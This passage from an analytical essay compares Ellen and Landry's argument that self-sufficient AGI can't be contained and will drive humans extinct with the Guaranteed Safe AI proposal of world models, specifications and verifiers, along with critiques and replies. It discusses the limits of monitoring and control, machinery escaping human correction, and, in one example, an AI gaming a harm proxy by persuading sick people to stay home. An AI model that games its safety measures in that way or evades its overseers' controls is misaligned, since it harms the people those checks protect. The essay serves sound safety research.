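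If the error has a known limit, the author can add a margin for it. Suppose the index never differs from actual wellbeing by more than 8 points. An index of 68 then guarantees wellbeing of at least 60, so a start of 78 is safe on every threshold. A proof of failure needs a margin in the other direction. The index has to fall below 32 before we can be sure that wellbeing is below 40, and with the weaker staff this can happen on the 32nd step instead of the 28th. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) gives a general version of such margins. A controller that can keep a system in a set with margin to spare can tolerate some disturbance and error in the model.

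The limit of 8 is the weak point. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the index with long interviews, but an estimate made before the AI arrived may not hold once the AI influences the answers. Mara might score 100 on an index of satisfaction while an objective list theorist put her wellbeing at 30. With an error of 70 points, a town would need an index of 130 to be sure of wellbeing of 60.

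An author can reduce the problem by requiring good results on several measures, such as what residents report, how often they see their friends and what they learn. Mara's assistant would then fail on friendship even though she is content. But each new measure makes K stricter, and it may become impossible to maintain. If two measures can each fall by 5 points a step and the staff can raise their total by only 5, the total can fall by 5 at every step after the second until at least one measure is too low.

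## Do the arguments and projects that rely on broad definitions hold up?

The guarantee for the town depended on an index, a limit on how fast it could fall and a limit on how fast the staff could raise it. Nobody has ready-made figures like these for AI in the real world. Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry nevertheless argue that no method can keep AGI within the conditions humans need. The researchers behind an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI think engineers can prove that an AI system will stay within limits people have chosen.

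### Self-sufficient learning machinery

Ellen defines AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery. It is self-sufficient if it can run, repair and manufacture its own components without people. It learns by varying its own code and keeping the versions that work, across several domains. It is machinery if it consists of standardised artificial parts instead of living tissue. He avoids the word "machine" because AI systems can copy and exchange parts so freely that nobody could tell where one machine ends and another begins. A network of mines, power stations and chip factories that learned and ran without people would therefore be an AGI, even if no single computer controlled it.

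This definition is narrower than most in one respect, because it requires the machinery to be self-sufficient. Suppose an AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work but depends on human technicians to repair its data centres. It could be an AGI under OpenAI's Charter but not under Ellen's definition, so a proof about self-sufficient machinery would not cover it. Ellen expects companies to keep replacing workers with cheaper machines, which could eventually remove people from whole production chains. But this is an economic forecast, and governments could prevent that outcome, for example by requiring human staff in chip factories. *Limits to Control*, which describes a research programme on this subject, uses the clearer term "fully autonomous AI" for much the same machinery.

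Ellen defines control as a five-step loop in which machinery senses its surroundings, models them, simulates how effects will spread, compares those effects with reference values, and corrects the ones that deviate. For example, an automated chemical plant might measure the chlorine in the air, update its model of the weather, simulate where the gas will drift, compare the forecast with a safe limit, and close a valve.

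An impossibility proof needs a lenient definition of control, but this one leaves out protection that works without a loop, such as a wall around the plant. One commenter objected that designers could give an AI the right goal before it ever acted, and then need no loop to correct it. Ellen replied that the world is too complex for any finite machine to model completely, so even a well-designed AI has to keep detecting and correcting its errors. Ellen is probably right about an AI that acts for centuries, but he would still have to show that passive barriers such as walls and filters can't make up for what the loop misses.

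*Limits to Control* calls an AI safe if the ambient conditions its operations cause stay within the range humans need to survive. K, the set of acceptable states, is here a set of temperatures, pressures, oxygen levels and so on. The standard is positive in form but about as lenient as "does not kill everyone", which suits an impossibility proof. Taken literally, it is even more lenient, because an AI that shot everyone would still count as safe if the ambient conditions it caused stayed within that range.

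However, the range is less definite than it looks, because buildings and spacecraft let people live at the South Pole and in orbit. If a few thousand people in sealed habitats count as human survival, the acceptable range is much wider, and a proof has to show that the habitats would fail too.

### Two claims about extinction

Ellen makes two claims about AGI that need very different evidence:

- Uncontainability: nobody can establish, by any means, a sound statistical guarantee that the probability of AGI killing all humans over the long term stays below some reasonable percentage, X.
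- Convergence: given enough time, the probability that AGI kills all humans approaches 100%, and it is impossible for this trend to be otherwise.

Uncontainability concerns what people can show, so it does not imply convergence, which concerns what will happen. If nobody can open or scan a crate, nobody may be able to put a sound limit on the chance that it contains a bomb, even if it is full of books. Convergence does imply uncontainability, at least over an unlimited period, because if the risk approaches 100%, no sound method can establish that it will always stay below a lower figure.

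The strength of the first claim depends on X, which Ellen doesn't specify. If X is 50%, the claim is that nobody can ever show that AGI is less than 50% likely to kill us, which would be a remarkable result. If X is one in a billion, the claim is much easier to accept, but it may also be true of technologies that hardly anyone wants to ban. The claim also depends on the period. *Limits to Control* defines "long term" as for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice, and a guarantee could be possible for hundreds of years but not for ever.

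Ellen thinks that uncontainability alone is enough reason, by the precautionary principle, never to come close to building AGI. But a rule against any technology that can't be guaranteed safe for society as a whole would also have prohibited aeroplanes. In his own example, the Wright brothers could have tested whether a plane was likely to crash, but they couldn't have given that guarantee, and planes later dropped nuclear bombs. Ellen answers that people build planes and can choose which ones to keep building, whereas AGI would build itself. This difference is important, but it concerns what AGI would do without us, so it supports convergence more than it supports a general demand for guarantees.

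Convergence can be stated exactly. Let h₁ be the risk of extinction in the first year, h₂ the risk in the second year if people survive the first, and so on. Then

chance of surviving n years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

As long as no single year's risk is 100%, this product shrinks to zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. If the risk halves every year, as in the earlier example about control, the sum is finite, so the product stays above zero. Risks of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on add up to infinity, so extinction is eventually certain, but it would take more than 10^29 years for extinction to become more likely than not.

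Certainty in the long run is therefore not alarming by itself. A constant risk of one in a million a year also makes extinction certain eventually, but the chance within 500 years is only 0.05%. The rate matters, and Landry estimates that the machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. For a 99% chance of extinction in that time, a constant yearly risk would have to be about 0.9%. A reader who accepts that extinction is certain eventually can still reject this estimate.

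### Can anyone monitor every effect?

Ellen left formal reasoning out of his explanation to keep it short. We can reconstruct his case for uncontainability as follows:

1. To limit the risk, somebody must control the machinery's effects on the world.
2. Controlling effects requires detecting and correcting them.
3. It takes several components to monitor everything that one component does to its surroundings, and those components have effects of their own.
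4. Therefore, the machinery cannot monitor all of its effects.
5. Some of the effects it misses could build up until they kill everyone.
6. Therefore, nobody can put a limit on the risk.

The third premise is plausible if "everything" includes each component's heat, vibration and wear. If every component needed three others to monitor it, those three would need nine more, and so on, so some components would always be unmonitored. But the conclusion follows only if limiting the risk requires monitoring every effect, and often it doesn't. For example, a thermostat keeps a room within a degree of its setting without tracking individual air molecules.

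Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete and asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. The crucial premise in a later defence of his argument is that the necessary control is strictly greater than the control any system could have. Proving this would require measuring both quantities on the same scale. Ashby's law provides a scale in bits, but only under assumptions about how disturbances lead to outcomes, and Ellen gives no figures for either quantity.

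One commenter suggested using so many safeguards that disaster would require all of them to fail at once. Ellen replied that this works in aircraft because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to protect, whereas learning machinery would keep changing in ways its original safeguards weren't designed to handle. This is a good objection to safeguards that depend on how the machinery works, but a weaker one to safeguards that measure results. An oxygen sensor, for example, detects a shortage whatever the machinery has learned, though it helps only if the machinery hasn't disabled it and something can restore the oxygen in time.

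### Selection without a goal

The case for convergence depends on what Ellen and Landry call substrate needs, the physical conditions in which artificial components last and multiply. They distinguish it from the better-known argument that an AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Their argument doesn't require the machinery to want anything:

1. Components vary, and those whose effects happen to help them survive or multiply become more common.
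2. Artificial components need, or benefit from, conditions that would kill humans, such as the extreme heat and toxic chemicals of chip manufacture.
3. Therefore, selection favours components that shift the environment towards those conditions.
4. Control can correct only a small part of the machinery's effects, while selection can act on all of them.
5. Therefore, the environment eventually leaves the range in which humans can survive.

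Suppose that the number of machines that clean their exhaust grows by 5% a year, and the number that skip the cleaning grows by 10% because they save energy. If one machine in a million is dirty at first, dirty machines will be as common as clean ones after about 297 years, even though no machine aimed to pollute. Ellen and Landry have this sort of process in mind, and it is a real danger.

Now suppose that inspectors destroy 5% of the dirty machines each year. The number of dirty machines then grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 a year, which is less than the clean machines' 1.05, so the dirty machines' share falls. The inspectors monitor only one of the machines' many effects, but that is enough to reverse selection. The fourth premise can therefore be true while the conclusion is false.

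To repair the argument, Ellen would need to show that dangerous variants will keep arising that multiply faster than others and that inspectors can't detect or remove quickly enough. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics make this plausible, but doctors still control many infections. Whether inspectors can keep up is an empirical question about how fast such variants arise and spread compared with how fast inspectors can find and remove them.

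Critics have made related objections in long exchanges with Ellen. One asked why machines would have to take over the Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that nothing would make the whole population leave, and that the machines that stayed would have an advantage because leaving takes resources. This is a good reply to the hope that the machines will all go away, but it doesn't show that nobody could restrain the ones that stay.

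The same critic pointed out that most Hindus have refused to eat cows for thousands of years, although cows are edible and humans are far more intelligent. This looks like successful restraint by a whole culture. Ellen replied that about 4,000 years is short in evolutionary terms, and that humans and cows need similar conditions and benefit each other. Calling 4,000 years short can be consistent with Landry's estimate of less than 500 years, because Ellen and Landry expect machines to reproduce much faster than humans. At 25 years per generation, 4,000 years is 160 human generations, while 500 years would be 6,000 generations of machines that reproduced every month. The example shows that restraint can last a long time, but it doesn't show that machines would maintain it.

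The critic's best objection was that it is easy to describe imaginary worlds in which a control system does manage its own evolution. The town with its original staff and a high enough start is such a world if we assume that unforeseen mutations cause the falls in the index. Convergence is therefore not logically necessary, and its defenders have to show what makes the real world different. Ellen answered by repeating the fourth premise, that control is finite and selection acts on everything. According to Ellen, another reader thought this step was more asserted than proven, and that seems right.

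Ellen also remarked that even if safety were impossible only in practice, that would be enough reason to restrict AI development. Someone who agrees doesn't need to claim that extinction is certain, and would do better to defend a specific estimate of the risk.

*Limits to Control* lists fundamental limits, impossibility theorems and models of the threats that exceed those limits as things the field aims to discover and verify. By the paper's own standard, verifying an argument means checking that its premises are empirically sound and its steps are valid. The agenda for a June 2025 workshop included a talk by the researcher Anders Sandberg on whether any theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything". That depends on whether a limit applies to a dangerous effect. For example, a signal takes at least about three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. This delay rules out correcting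 from Earth a fault on Mars that kills people in seconds, but not one that takes a month to do so.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

An engineer can avoid claims about every AGI by asking what it would take to guarantee the safety of one system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
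- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam. The world model might allow any inflow from 0 to 50 units a day, and the specification might require the water to stay below 90 metres. The verifier checks each gate setting the AI proposes against every permitted inflow. The dam's machinery carries out only the settings that pass, so nobody has to understand how the AI chose them.

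The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 97% for 30 steps but only about 37% for 1,000.

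They rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds what would settle a borderline case.

| Level | Kind of specification | What settles a borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | Their verdict |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | The AI's interpretation |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The formula |
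| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | The networks |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit | The audited parts |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | The formula |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in every context | The complete specification |

At level 4, a specification can use exact logic with imprecise concepts. For example, it could state "no human is harmed" in formal logic but use a neural network to classify what counts as harm. A proof would then show that the network never detects harm in the model, which is reassuring only if the network classifies harm as we would.

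Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that "harm" is vague. To stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice, a specification would need a very detailed world model, because advice can have unexpected consequences. Prohibiting only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. An easily measured substitute for harm may also stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. If a specification measured harm by hospital admissions, for example, an AI could satisfy it by persuading sick people to stay at home.

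They suggest a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. This inner approximation suits a proof that a system is safe, although it may exclude useful systems. They also advise specifying the behaviour of a whole system where its parts are hard to describe. Nobody has a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise.

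Another suggestion is to use a distribution over several specifications, but this can hide a disagreement. Suppose an author gives equal weight to 20 definitions of harm, and an AI is certain to satisfy 19 of them and violate the one that counts loneliness as harm. The AI satisfies the specification with probability 95%, but people who care about loneliness should expect it to fail every time.

The paper's worked examples vary greatly in precision. An AI that translates programs between languages must produce a program that is equivalent to the original in the relevant respects and free of specified kinds of security flaw. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and a climate AI has to preserve the health of the ecosystem. A verifier can't check these last two requirements until somebody turns them into mathematics.

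### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If the causes are separate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

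*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) grants that every guarantee is about a model. But the model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 12 or 49. The limit on the town's monthly falls worked the same way.

How feasible it is to verify safety can depend heavily on the specification. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit before a machine manufactures it. Dickson objects that predicting how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating a human body over years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell was at the limit of what was possible, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that such a simulation would need extremely detailed data about the body. Google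 researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that nobody needs to predict the whole illness. To show that a virus can't infect humans, it is enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as conservative specifications often do. It is much easier than Dickson's simulation, but it covers less. For example, it doesn't address Dickson's point that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

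Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes an even simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine must refuse to make anything else. The specification is exact because a computer can check whether a sequence is on the list. The board still has to interpret the vague word "safe" when it draws up the list, but the proof doesn't need a definition of it. If the board permits a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and still satisfy its specification.

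One commenter called Dickson's article a straw man because he attacks the full simulation when the proposals include much narrower checks. The criticism is only partly fair. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the modest aim of building machines that provably cannot make listed pathogens. But they also suggest verifying the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and Dickson's objections are relevant to that.

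Dickson also interprets the approach as promising a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be that the chance of a harmful outcome is no higher than a stated limit. This removes the demand for perfection, but an author still has to justify that limit. A proof that the chance is below 1% in a model is weak evidence about the real chance if the model leaves out the most likely cause of failure.

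Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods, and Ammann responds with a design that needs only short ones. An advanced AI controls the system as long as the verifier can show that, for at least the next two steps, a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Otherwise the backup takes over. For example, a drone's AI could fly it anywhere as long as the drone always had enough battery to land. The specification is "the backup can still recover", so the verifier never has to check whether the AI's plan is good, though someone must verify the backup beforehand.

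Dickson's last objection is that even a perfect proof may not describe the machine in front of us, which could have a faulty chip or a secret modification. Ammann suggests linking the proof to the machine with cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but somebody would have to inspect the hardware, which is close to what Dickson says any such guarantee would require.

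In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification but that many papers on it claim too much. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware", a product that is advertised but never delivered. He complains that its advocates describe closed, well-understood tasks when discussing whether it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when discussing why it matters. Ammann's reply partly supports this complaint. She recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains but doubts that it suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

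Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system in operation, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if its advocates believed they had a guarantee. This doesn't follow, because the guarantee is conditional. The town's guarantee holds only if the index never falls by more than 5 points in a month, so it makes sense to check each month whether it has.

### What engineers have verified

Engineers had verified some impressive systems before anyone proposed Guaranteed Safe AI. Ammann mentions seL4, the small core of an operating system with a complete formal proof, and a US defence programme that showed formal methods could remove exploitable bugs. The specifications in these projects concern what software does inside a computer, not anything like "no harm", so the world model can be simple.

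In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small experiment in which a neural network had learned to add numbers, but nobody knew how. An automated tool studied the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It shows that engineers can sometimes replace an opaque network with a program they can verify, but addition has a specification that everyone already agrees on.

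Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann, the programme is paying researchers to develop a language for writing world models that can represent several kinds of uncertainty. Such a language would help an author state a specification exactly, but it wouldn't determine what the specification should include. In early 2025 one defender of the approach conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. The defender still thought it unfair to call the approach vaporware less than a year after the paper, when ARIA and others were funding many projects that could test it.

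AI had progressed faster at proving theorems than at modelling the world. Ammann reports that AI systems' success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects much less help with models and specifications. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also suggest parts of a model and find cases its authors overlooked, such as a state of the hospital in which every patient is sedated. The assistants could then ask people whether that state is acceptable, which is safer than leaving an AI to decide.

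### Where the vagueness goes

| | Ellen and Landry | Dalrymple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Self-sufficient learning machinery | An AI that comes with a quantitative guarantee |
| What "safe" requires | Conditions that humans can survive | Whatever the specification for the task states |
| Period | Centuries, or for ever | As short as the operators choose |
| Vague or missing terms | X, the range for survival, and how much control is necessary | "Harm" and similar words in broad specifications |
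| Main unproved premise | Selection outpaces every form of correction | The world model includes everything relevant |

Ellen and Landry already have a fairly clear standard of safety, so making it more precise would do little to repair their argument. They most need evidence about how fast dangerous variants would arise and how fast people or machines could remove them. Dalrymple and colleagues can make a narrow specification as exact as they like, but for a broad one they would have to answer every question about harm and wellbeing that the narrow one avoided.

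The two positions are largely compatible. An AI that operates a dam for a month, under a verifier and with a backup, is not self-sufficient machinery, so proving that the AI is safe would not refute Ellen. A proof that nobody can control self-sufficient machinery for 500 years would not show that the dam is dangerous either.

They do conflict over whether anyone could model the world well enough to guarantee the safety of powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This may work as a reply to people who fear an AI that makes plans, but it doesn't work against Ellen's argument, because selection among components doesn't need a plan or a model.

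We can use the formula for errors in the world model to state the remaining disagreement. Suppose the specification requires conditions on Earth to stay within the range humans need for 500 years, and each step lasts a day. For the formula to guarantee at least a 90% chance of success over these 182,500 steps, the daily chance of an error in the model must be at most about one in 1.7 million. Ellen could reasonably doubt that anyone will show a model of the whole Earth to be that reliable. But this would support only uncontainability, for one value of X and one method of proof, not his claim that extinction is certain.
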